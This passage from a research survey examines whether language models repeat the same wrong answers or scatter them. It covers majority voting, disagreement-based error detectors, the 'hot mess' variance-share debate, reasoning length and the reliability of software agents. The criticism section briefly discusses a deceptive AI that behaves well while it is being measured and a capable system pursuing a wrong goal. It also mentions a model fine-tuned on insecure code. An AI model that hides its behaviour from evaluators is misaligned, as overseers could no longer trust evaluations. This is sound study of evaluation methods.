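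Part of this consistency depends on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them for 48 questions, the content of the full model's majority answer stayed the same across orders on only 56% of questions, and mini's on 35%. Some repeated errors would therefore disappear if the options were in a different order. A few GPQA questions also seem to have the wrong answer marked as correct, which makes a right answer look like a repeated error.

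The pattern did not extend to AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Average agreement there was 46% for both mini and the full model. A small follow-up on three Claude models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, also found no steady trend. High-agreement answers were wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compares models of known size. Each model answered every problem eight times at temperature 0.6. For problems with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them matched. Unlike the variance share that Hägele and colleagues use, this measure ignores switching between right and wrong answers.

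| Models compared | MATH-500 (open-ended mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (4 options) | MMLU-Pro (10 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-Think, 7B → 32B | 48% → 71% | 66% → 72% | 62% → 73% |
| Gemma-3, 12B → 27B | 41% → 44% | 62% → 72% | 63% → 64% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning on, 8B → 32B | 51% → 49% | 77% → 74% | 75% → 77% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning off, 8B → 32B | 38% → 30% | 65% → 61% | 60% → 59% |

The larger model repeated the same wrong answer more often in all six Olmo and Gemma comparisons, but less often in five of the six Qwen3 comparisons. Many of the differences are small, and the averages for the two models in a pair cover different problems because the models fail on different ones. These results do not support the claim that larger models generally repeat wrong answers more often.

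### What a vote removes and what it entrenches

Voting over a model's samples, a method called self-consistency, raises accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and its wrong answer to each question is always the same. A vote over 15 samples is right 79% of the time on the first question and 21% on the second. With 51 samples, the figures are about 93% and 7%. Average accuracy across the two questions stays at 50%.

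With enough samples, majority-vote accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling. A wrong answer can lower the ceiling without being repeated in Tan and colleagues' strict sense, because it only has to be more common than the right one. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that on 6.6% of MATH-500 problems, nine samples included the correct answer, but a wrong answer outvoted it. The figure was the same for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B.

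When questions are hard, voting among a model's repeated answers can lower accuracy on most of them. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each GPQA Diamond question at temperature 0.7 and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample. The vote was less accurate on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B.

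Both results can hold because many of the losses are small. If a model is right 5% of the time on a question, voting can lower its accuracy there by at most 5 percentage points, but the question still counts as one that voting harmed. When the right answer is the most common one, at 60%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 40 points. Llama-3-8B also scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

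Agreement among samples was not a reliable guide to whether the majority answer was right. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna also tested a rule that accepted the majority answer from eight samples if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise used the majority answer from 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always using 64 samples, so the rule saved computation but did not avoid the harmful votes.

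Stronger models gain fewer points from voting on familiar benchmarks. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, using a second model to choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, 20 samples raised Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 points. On MATH-500, 15 samples raised the Pro model's accuracy from 98% to 99.6%, using about 15 times as many tokens.

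Loo argues that strong models' samples are nearly identical, so voting among them can improve little. That is a good argument about cost, but the Pro model's gain removed four-fifths of its errors. Unless the second model corrected answers by its own reasoning, most of the Pro model's few errors must have varied from sample to sample.

Dividing the accuracy gain from voting by the single-sample error rate gives the share of errors that voting removes, which should fall if models repeat their wrong answers more often. On MATH-500, Althoubi found that an eight-sample vote gained 1.1 points for the four models with reasoning on and 3.5 points for the four without it, but removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. In each of the four size pairs, voting removed a smaller share of the larger model's errors. The share fell from 24% to 17% for Olmo and by at most about 2 points for the others.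 Each difference amounts to fewer than two questions out of 500, so the trend could easily be chance.

Giving more weight to confident answers did not help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### Detectors that rely on disagreement

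Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy, a disagreement-based detector, was weak on repeated errors. It groups a model's sampled answers by meaning, and a wide spread of meanings is taken as a sign of error. They compared it with several other detectors on answers from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. The ranges below cover all four models on both SciQ and TriviaQA.

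| Detector | Score on inconsistent errors | Score on repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's activity added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

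Semantic entropy fails to detect repeated errors almost by definition. If every sample has the same meaning, the entropy is zero, which is supposed to indicate a reliable answer. Its AUROC can even fall below 0.5, because the samples for some correct answers vary in meaning. For example, if all the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.4, counting ties as half.

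The other detectors don't depend on resampling, so their lower scores are more informative. Even the classifier trained on internal activity was worse at separating repeated errors from right answers. Adding a second model helped, probably because the two models seldom repeat the same errors. Llama-3.1-70B made a repeated error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B did. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, second models with 70 or 72 billion parameters helped more than ones with 3 billion.

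Instruction tuning seems to make this problem worse. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. For 68.4% of the tuned models' confident errors, all ten new samples at temperature 0.7 repeated the error.

Agreement can still score well on a test that includes every kind of error. In Althoubi's experiments on MATH-500, it scored between 0.92 and 0.96 for the Qwen3 models. The risk is in the errors that remain among high-agreement answers. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured this for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. Instead of resampling, they mostly changed the input, for example by rewording questions or reordering options. Keeping only the answers with a consistency score of at least 0.8 would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 60% of all errors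 would have passed the filter. For 78% of the errors that passed, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

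## Whether the variance share of error grows with model size

In most resampling experiments, repeated errors make up a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had conjectured roughly the opposite. His hot mess theory holds that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, and a footnote restates it as a testable prediction that variance will dominate AI systems' errors, and bias will matter less, as the systems become more capable. He tested the theory by surveying 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 organisms, well-known people, institutions and machine learning models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behavior. Among living creatures, institutions and models alike, a higher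 rank for intelligence went with a lower rank for coherence. However, the survey records opinions, the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein notes that people may find clever behavior incoherent simply because they don't understand its purpose.

### A share can rise while errors fall

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein tested this version with Hägele and colleagues. They use the variance share of error, or error-incoherence, and draw at least 30 answers to each question from a fixed model:

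error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

where both sums run over the questions. A value of 0 means that all the error is systematic, and a value of 1 means that all of it is scatter. Questions that a model always answers correctly add nothing to either sum, so the ratio describes only the remaining error.

Bias and variance both tend to fall as models grow, so whether variance's share of the error rises depends on which falls faster. Suppose that each contributes 0.20 to a small model's error, and that every tenfold increase in parameters divides the bias by four and the variance by two. A model ten times larger then has a bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10, so the variance share has risen from 50% to 67%. At a hundred times the size, the share is 80%. The share rises even though the larger models have less variance as well as less bias. If this trend continued indefinitely, the total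 error would approach zero and variance would make up nearly all of it.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Hägele and colleagues compared model sizes mainly within the Qwen3 family, using models with up to 32 billion parameters and reasoning switched on. They gave the models 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and sorted the questions into five equal groups by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy was lower in the groups with longer reasoning, so they treated reasoning length as a measure of difficulty.

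Larger models did better on every group of questions, and performance improved fastest on the hardest group. The variance share of error fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest group, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend in the hardest group noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group. Variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones, and in the hardest group it fell more slowly than bias.

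On the hardest MMLU questions, the variance share also rose with model size in Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters), but not in Llama 3. On the hardest questions in GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, it tended to rise in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. These results suggest that whether the share rises or falls with model size depends on question difficulty, with Llama 3 on MMLU as an exception. They do not support a general rule that larger models have a higher variance share.

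The way the questions were grouped may exaggerate the contrast. The hardest group contains the questions on which the largest model reasoned longest, and long reasoning tends to come with more variable answers. The grouping therefore selects questions on which the largest model's answers vary, whether or not the smaller models' answers do. This would push the trend upward in the hardest group and downward in the easiest. Reasoning lengths are correlated across model sizes, which limits the effect, but grouping the questions with a model from outside the comparison would have been safer.

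### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also built a controlled test of whether a network learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a position given by four numbers, b is the lowest point of the bowl, and the matrix A sets the bowl's shape. The bowl curves 50 times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its shallowest. The training data came from 20,000 descents of 4,096 steps each. The network takes the current position as a string of digits and outputs the next step in the same format.

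The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. In the test, each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 random points, starting every step where its previous one had ended. Bias measures how far the average end point lies from b, and variance measures how widely the end points scatter. Both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell much faster, so the variance share rose. Small networks strayed from the path and stalled, which kept their variance down. Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to carry out a long sequence of steps.

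This variance differs from the scatter between repeated answers. The networks always wrote the most probable digit, so a second run from the same starting point would follow the same path, and the variance must come from the different starting points. For example, suppose the lowest point is at 0 on a line, and a network that starts from 1 or −1 always stops 0.1 short of it. The end points are 0.1 and −0.1, which average to 0. The decomposition therefore assigns the whole error to variance and none to bias, although each error would recur exactly if the run were repeated. The experiment shows that larger networks' errors tend less toward one common direction, but it does not test whether the same error recurs when the same task is repeated.

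### Criticism and replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, criticises research from the fellowship programme of the AI company Anthropic. Among other objections, RobertM argues that the paper's abstract gives too much weight to the cases in which the variance share rises with model size, since in most of the experiments it stayed level or fell. Gemma 3's share fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest, and the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise.

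Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments. He counted a clear positive relationship in two of three settings, the survey and the imitation of an optimiser, and a mixed one in the tests of language models. But the survey rests on 11 raters' opinions, and the networks that imitate an optimiser are thousands of times smaller than ordinary language models. Only the mixed result comes from real language models. His own summary, that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce the variance share, is a weaker claim and fits the data.

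RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence", which most readers take to mean confused or self-defeating behavior. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfect, but it would count as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error would be variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors conceded in the comments that the word had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. That name leaves out two other things people might mean by coherence: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single transcript are related.

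Hägele and colleagues then revised their wording. Their updated blog post uses "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent". The current paper mostly uses "error-incoherence", although the abstract they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, still has the old term.

The most far-reaching dispute is about future AI. According to the paper's abstract, advanced systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. RobertM argues that the experiments could not support this prediction even if the trend with size were clear. The small networks in the optimiser test missed the target because they lacked ability, and had no rival goal. And a deceptive system could behave well for as long as anyone was measuring it.

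Sohl-Dickstein answered that deception would count as bias, since a deceptive system consistently produces an outcome that nobody intended. He would also much prefer a system with tiny bias and larger variance, because any bad goal it pursued would probably differ between copies of the system and over time. He expects trends measured in small systems to predict the errors of very capable ones better than thought experiments do. He and RobertM could both be right about deception, because the harmful outcome would appear as bias, but only in a test that included the situation where the system misbehaves.

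David Johnston, commenting on the critique, gave a more specific reason why the measurements might be relevant. He argued that a highly capable system with a wrong goal would know the best action for that goal and usually take it, so its failures should be consistent. High variance and low bias in very capable models would count against this scenario, but Johnston considers the existing results extremely weak evidence. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in many games is deliberately random, so variation between runs is not always a fault. This doesn't affect the multiple-choice results, where each question has one right answer, but it matters for predictions about systems that negotiate or compete.

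The author who conceded the point about wording also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligent systems.

### What the ratio counts

Graham and colleagues later traced part of the problem to how the measure is calculated. In the size comparisons, each sampled answer is a single letter. For the Kullback-Leibler version, the software assigns the chosen letter a probability of almost 1 and every other letter a probability of δ = 10⁻¹². Let L = −ln δ, which is about 27.6. Let p(g) be the share of samples that give the correct answer and p(m) the share that give the most common answer. The terms for one question follow in three steps.

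1. A correct sample costs almost nothing, and a wrong one costs L. The average error is therefore about (1 − p(g)) L.
2. The central prediction averages the logarithms of the probabilities. An option with a share p of the samples has an average logarithm of −(1 − p) L. After rescaling, the most common answer has a probability close to 1, and the correct answer has about δ raised to the power p(m) − p(g). The bias is therefore about (p(m) − p(g)) L.
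3. The variance is the remainder, (1 − p(m)) L.

L cancels when the variance is divided by the error, which leaves

error-incoherence ≈ Σ (1 − p(m)) / Σ (1 − p(g))

This is the number of samples that depart from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong samples.

Because δ is so small, the central prediction puts almost all its probability on the majority answer, even when the majority is modest. If eight of nine samples agree, the ninth sample's answer gets a probability of less than one in a billion. When the majority is right, the bias is therefore practically zero, and the occasional mistake counts entirely as variance, however rare. Graham and colleagues checked this by running the released code on invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question.

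| Nine answers, where A is correct | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| 8 × A, 1 × B | 1.000 |
| 1 × A, 8 × B | 0.125 |
| 4 × A, 3 × B, 2 × C | 0.997 |
| 3 × A, 3 × B, 3 × C | 0.940 |

In each of the first two rows, one sample differs from the majority, so the answers are equally consistent. The first row has one wrong sample, which gives 1/1 = 1. The second has eight, which gives 1/8 = 0.125. A model that is right eight times in nine therefore gets the maximum incoherence score, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine gets a low score. A model that leans towards the right answer also scores higher than one that picks at random.

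Per 100 samples, the smaller of the two hypothetical models introduced earlier departs from its usual answer 12 times and is wrong 48 times, so its variance share is 12/48 = 25%. The larger model departs 4.5 times and is wrong 9.5 times, so its share is 47%. The share rises even though self-disagreement falls from 14.4% to 6.3%. All 12 of the small model's departures are correct answers to questions it usually gets wrong, so its 25% is the ratio of these correct answers to its mistakes, not a fraction of its mistakes.

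Questions that a model always gets wrong in the same way add to its error but not to its variance, so they keep a weak model's variance share low. As larger models learn to answer these questions, the share rises, even if the models depart from their usual answers less often. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone can produce the trend reported for hard questions.

Higher accuracy can raise the variance share, but it doesn't have to. Suppose a small model answers 100 easy questions and is always right on 70 of them, right 80% of the time on another 25, and always wrong on 5. It makes an average of 10 errors per pass, half of them on the 25 questions it answers inconsistently, so its variance share is 50%. If a larger model always answers those 25 questions correctly but still misses the other 5, its variance share is zero. The observed fall in variance share on easy questions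 fits this pattern. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the fall, because Hägele and colleagues assume that every label is correct, so a model that reliably gives the right answer to a mislabelled question appears to make a consistent error.

### Less varied answers from the same data

Graham and colleagues also measured answer entropy, self-disagreement, flip rate and lapse rate (how often a model misses a question it usually gets right) in the data behind the size comparisons. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on the hardest fifth of MMLU, the full GPQA set and the hardest fifth of GPQA. But the variance share on the hardest MMLU questions was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

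These results contradict the idea that larger models in these families answer hard questions more erratically. The grouping of questions strengthens the evidence, because it favors questions on which the largest model's answers vary, and even on those its answers varied less than the smaller models' did. The results also undermine the abstract's inference that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence. Variance could account for 100% of the error at every model size while the error itself shrank towards zero, so a high variance share doesn't rule out eliminating the variation.

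However, the four measures do not show whether larger models' remaining errors are more consistent. Entropy, self-disagreement and flip rate can fall simply because a model answers more questions correctly every time. The lapse rate is more informative, because greater accuracy need not reduce it. In the two-model example, it rises from zero on the 40 questions the small model usually gets right to 4.7% on the 95 the large model usually gets right. By contrast, it fell in all three real families. But the lapse rate covers only questions that a model usually gets right, so it omits the errors that are most likely to recur.

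### Whether a share of the remaining error is worth measuring

A user who has just received a wrong answer may want to know whether asking again would help. That question concerns only errors, so a share of the remaining error is a reasonable measure. The table applies the measures to a single question with one possible wrong answer.

| Chance of a right answer | Self-disagreement | Chance that a wrong answer recurs | Variance share, Kullback-Leibler version | Variance share, Brier version |
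|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 90% | 11% | 10% |
| 30% | 42% | 70% | 43% | 30% |
| 70% | 42% | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| 90% | 18% | 10% | 100% | 90% |

A model disagrees with itself equally often at 10% and 90% accuracy, but a wrong answer is nine times as likely to recur at 10%. The variance share captures this difference. The Kullback-Leibler version exaggerates it by counting all the error as variance once the right answer is the most common one, even though a wrong answer still has a 30% chance of recurring at 70% accuracy.

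The Brier version has no such ceiling. When a question has only one possible wrong answer, the variance share equals the chance that a wrong answer will not recur when the question is asked again. When there are several, the share is the average of two chances: that the next answer is right, and that it differs from the wrong answer just given. The share still rises with accuracy on a question, as it should, because a model that is usually right will usually correct a wrong answer when asked again. This would be a defect only if the share were used to measure how erratic a model is.

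Hägele and colleagues report broadly the same trends with the Brier version, so the tiny δ alone does not explain the rise on the hardest questions. The two versions differ slightly for Gemma 3 and Llama 3, which sometimes gave no readable answer, in which case the software assigned equal probabilities to all the options. With four options, a non-answer adds about 1.4 to the Kullback-Leibler error, while a wrong letter adds 27.6. In the Brier version, they add 0.75 and 2. Non-answers therefore barely count in the Kullback-Leibler version, which could distort a comparison if smaller models give more of them.

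The 0/1 version has no variance share, so the objection to the ratio does not apply to it. Its variance, the flip rate, was lower in the largest models than in the smallest. For the two hypothetical models, all three versions lead to the same conclusion about the rates of decline.

| Version | Bias, small → large model | Variance, small → large model | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler, in units of L | 0.36 → 0.05 | 0.12 → 0.045 | 25% → 47% |
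| Brier | 0.816 → 0.127 | 0.144 → 0.063 | 15% → 33% |
| 0/1 | 0.60 → 0.05 | 0.12 → 0.045 | not defined |

Bias falls faster than variance in every row. Despite the critique, this still holds for errors on the hardest questions for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, although the trend is noisy. The optimiser experiment avoids the problem with δ because it decomposes ordinary squared distances, but its variance comes from different starting points rather than repeated attempts.

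The surviving result is also compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that repeated errors make up a growing share of mistakes, because their definition leaves out occasional lapses that count fully towards the variance share. Comparing the two findings directly would require the chance that a wrong answer recurs, calculated for each model size within the same groups of questions. The 30 stored answers per question would be enough for this.

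### Counting contradictions

Graham and colleagues also devised a test that does not score answers as right or wrong. They wrote 175 short questions on which a sensible respondent should have a settled position. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and another whether the finder of a lost wallet may keep the cash. They put each question to a model 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the 20 responses and grouped them, separating any that no single person could sincerely hold together. Differences in wording do not count as inconsistency, and neither does a refusal if the model refuses every time.

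The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely contradicted themselves. Depending on the model, all 20 responses were compatible on 71% to 94% of questions. The average entropy of the groups was 0.06. One differing response among 20 gives an entropy of about 0.20, so the average is equivalent to one differing response on three questions in ten and none on the rest. The sorting was fairly reliable: when Claude Opus 4.8 repeated it with the responses in a different order, the two sortings matched 92% of the time on whether a set contained more than one position.

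This is good evidence that leading models seldom reverse themselves on clear questions, but Graham and colleagues warn that a low score does not prove a model is coherent. They chose questions on which a model has little excuse to contradict itself, and companies deliberately train their models to give particular answers to many of them. A model that gave the same bad advice all 20 times would also get a perfect score. The test is therefore of little use for judging how consistent errors are, and Graham and colleagues did not use it to look for a trend with model size.

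They did find that further training can greatly reduce consistency in a model of fixed size. They tested versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow material, such as code with hidden security flaws. The original model described itself the same way all 20 times, but the version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Its average entropy was 0.89, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question. That version also lost 16 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, so some of its contradictions may reflect damaged abilities. Other fine-tuned versions had no such loss but still contradicted themselves more than ordinary models. For two versions trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored normal consistency. Two models of different sizes may therefore differ in consistency because of their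 fine-tuning, even if size has no effect.

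## How reasoning length changes the consistency of errors

The comparisons of model size so far gave every model the same questions, but in practice people give more capable models longer tasks. A model that reasons before answering may write thousands of tokens. Hägele and colleagues found that errors varied more from run to run on questions that led to longer reasoning, and that this variation was much more strongly associated with length than with model size. Length itself may not cause the variation, because models also reason longer about harder questions.

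### Small differences over many steps

Each token a model generates depends on all the previous ones, so one different token changes the probabilities of everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examined this effect in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in steps. The study collected 60,000 runs of three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check each solution. Two runs of the same agent on the same problem typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. Runs can diverge even at temperature 0 because rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences.

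In one case, two temperature-0 runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens about a change to Django, a web framework. One run then searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place. The other searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of a wrong turn that ruins the task unless the model notices and repairs it. Most small differences matter less than such a wrong turn.

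| Steps | Runs that fail with no repairs | Runs that fail if the model repairs 90% of wrong turns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

Two runs are most likely to differ in outcome when about half of all runs fail. After 500 steps without repairs, almost every run fails, so pass-or-fail results look very consistent even though the runs went wrong in different places. Hägele and colleagues suggest that errors accumulating in this way may explain their length results, but they did not test this. They add that real-world actions are often impossible to undo.

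### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by a model's average reasoning length and computed the share of error due to variance in each group. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 on GPQA and on safety questions about topics such as being shut down. They also tested Qwen3 on MMLU. The variance share generally rose with reasoning length, at rates that differed between models. The safety results were noisier. The published charts omit question sets without a noticeable trend, so they probably make the pattern look more general than it is.

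On SWE-bench, the team measured reasoning length in actions instead of tokens. They ran each task 30 times and recorded which tests the agent's code passed. Each test has only two outcomes, so the variance share is roughly the chance that a test the agent failed in one run would pass in another. This chance rose with the number of actions for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. It rose most steeply for o3-mini, which started lowest.

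On GPQA, the relationship between reasoning length and variance's share of the error was nearly identical for every size of Qwen3, although the larger models were more accurate. Reasoning length also did not differ noticeably between the larger and smaller models. If this holds more widely, larger models could make less consistent errors in use simply because they are given longer tasks. Suppose variance makes up 30% of the error on short tasks and 60% on long ones, whatever the model. If 80% of a small model's error comes from short tasks and 80% of a large model's error comes from long ones, variance makes up 36% of the small model's total error and 54% of the large model's.

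### Results that do not need the variance share

The variance share tends to rise with accuracy, which complicates comparisons between model sizes. Accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning, so this effect would normally make the share fall with length. The share rose instead, which makes the length result harder to attribute to the measure itself. Mistakes in the answer key look like consistent errors, and they could still contribute to the result if they make up a larger fraction of the few errors on easy questions. Graham and colleagues re-measured only the size comparisons in their critique, so they did not test the length results directly.

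Two of the results do not use the ratio. On GPQA, the variance itself rose with reasoning length in the Kullback-Leibler, Brier and 0/1 versions. In the 0/1 version, this means the models departed from their usual answers more often. Bias also rose, but less steeply.

The other result comes from the safety questions with the answer options removed. Hägele and colleagues used a text embedding model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how widely the 30 lists for each question scattered. With few exceptions, the scatter rose with reasoning length. This is evidence that answers became more varied, but not that errors became less consistent, because the measure does not compare the answers with a right answer. Differences in wording may also add to the scatter.

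By contrast, the near-identical curves for Qwen3 and the results on multiple-choice safety questions depend on the variance share.

### Length or difficulty

A hard question can cause both long reasoning and varied answers. *U-Space* (2026) pooled three models and found that the median wrong answer came with 1.33 to 4.79 times as much generated text as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. Comparing questions with long and short reasoning therefore partly compares hard and easy questions. Human difficulty labels for GPQA questions don't help separate length from difficulty, because average reasoning length is similar across the three hardest categories. However, reasoning lengths are correlated between model families, so some property of the questions must affect them.

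To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's samples at the median reasoning length, and each SWE-bench task's runs at the median number of actions. In both tests, the longer half had a clearly higher variance share but a similar average accuracy or task score. For multiple-choice answers, the similar accuracy also removes the main objection to the variance share, because if both halves contain the same number of wrong answers, a higher share means that more answers differ from the most common one.

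However, the result may depend on the question rather than on how the model reasons. A short argument might support only one or two options, while a longer one could support any of them. Suppose a model gives 30 answers to the question about which planet has the shortest day.

| Samples | Jupiter (right) | Mercury | Venus | Earth | Flip rate | Variance share, Kullback-Leibler version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
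| 15 shortest | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 27% | 36% |
| 15 longest | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 67% | 91% |

Accuracy is the same in both rows, but the wrong answers are spread across more options when the arguments are longer. If this happened with any model, the correlation would be real but would not show that long reasoning makes models erratic.

Long reasoning may also accompany inconsistent errors without causing them, because a run that happens to start with a poor approach may both take longer and be more likely to end in an unusual answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) drew 16 runs per question from each of six models. The amount of unnecessary reasoning varied substantially between runs of the same model on the same question, so the length of a run depends partly on how that run happens to go.

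Deliberately changing the reasoning length is a more direct test. Althoubi describes an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues that forced models to keep reasoning after they would have stopped. The models' answers became more varied and less accurate. Longer reasoning can therefore cause variation, at least when it is forced. A model that has to continue after reaching an answer may behave differently from one that needs the extra reasoning to reach it.

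### Larger budgets and averaged answers

Users can set a reasoning budget, which roughly controls how much a model may reason before it answers. Hägele and colleagues tested o3-mini and o4-mini at low, medium and high settings, and Sonnet 4 with limits from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. On GPQA, larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. This drop was much smaller than the difference in variance share between the longer and shorter halves of each question's samples.

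The two results are compatible because a larger budget gives the model more room on every question, whereas sorting the samples by length picks out the runs in which the model took unusually long. The team suspects that larger budgets help models notice and correct mistakes, but their test of this was inconclusive. As a rough sign of backtracking, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" relative to the length of its reasoning. This frequency had no clear relationship with the variance share on GPQA, and on MMLU a higher frequency was associated with a higher share.

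Averaging several answers reduced variance much more reliably. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini, each giving a probability for every option. They averaged the probabilities from up to 32 answers at a time and compared ten such averages. Variance fell in proportion to one over the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same in the Brier version. For example, if bias and variance are both 0.10, averaging four answers reduces variance to 0.025 and its share of the combined total from 50% to 20%.

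As with averaged networks, this is simple arithmetic, so it does not explain why longer reasoning produces more variation. It also helps little with long real-world tasks, because an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually cannot start over.

### Turning reasoning on

Turning reasoning on has a different effect from making it longer. Qwen3 can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights, so Althoubi compared the two modes at 8 and 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. The median increase was 13 percentage points. It was 12 points when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes made at least two errors, so the difference in accuracy between the modes does not explain the increase.

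With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter model also gave fewer distinct answers to the open-ended problems in MATH-500, 339 instead of 522. Reasoning seems to steer the model towards particular mistakes. This is compatible with the length results of Hägele and colleagues, because a model can make more uniform errors when it reasons and still vary more on the questions where it reasons longest. The measures also differ, since only the variance share counts switches between right and wrong answers.

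Recent models' answers still vary from run to run, even on short questions. On the common-sense questions in *BrainBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking averaged 80.3% accuracy but was consistently right on only 74.0% of questions. GPT-4o mini, an older model without extended thinking, averaged 39.7% and was consistently right on 24.0%.

### How often agents repeat a failure

Agents' results vary considerably between attempts at the same task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent that operates ordinary software solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% every time. On the remaining 42% or so, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

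Bjarnason and colleagues report similar figures for five attempts on SWE-bench. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Agent | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in five | Solved all five times | After a failure, next four attempts also fail | After a success, next four also succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview (32 billion parameters) | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 72% | 45% |
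| Devstral-2 (123 billion parameters) | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 65% | 77% |

The larger model repeats its successes much more often, but its failures slightly less often. These results come from only one pair of models, which also differ in training, temperature and scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). With the scaffold that DeepSWE-preview used, Devstral-2 solved only about 35% of tasks per attempt, so the scaffold alone can matter more than the difference between the models. A repeated failure here means only that the tests failed again, and the agent may have written different faulty code each time.

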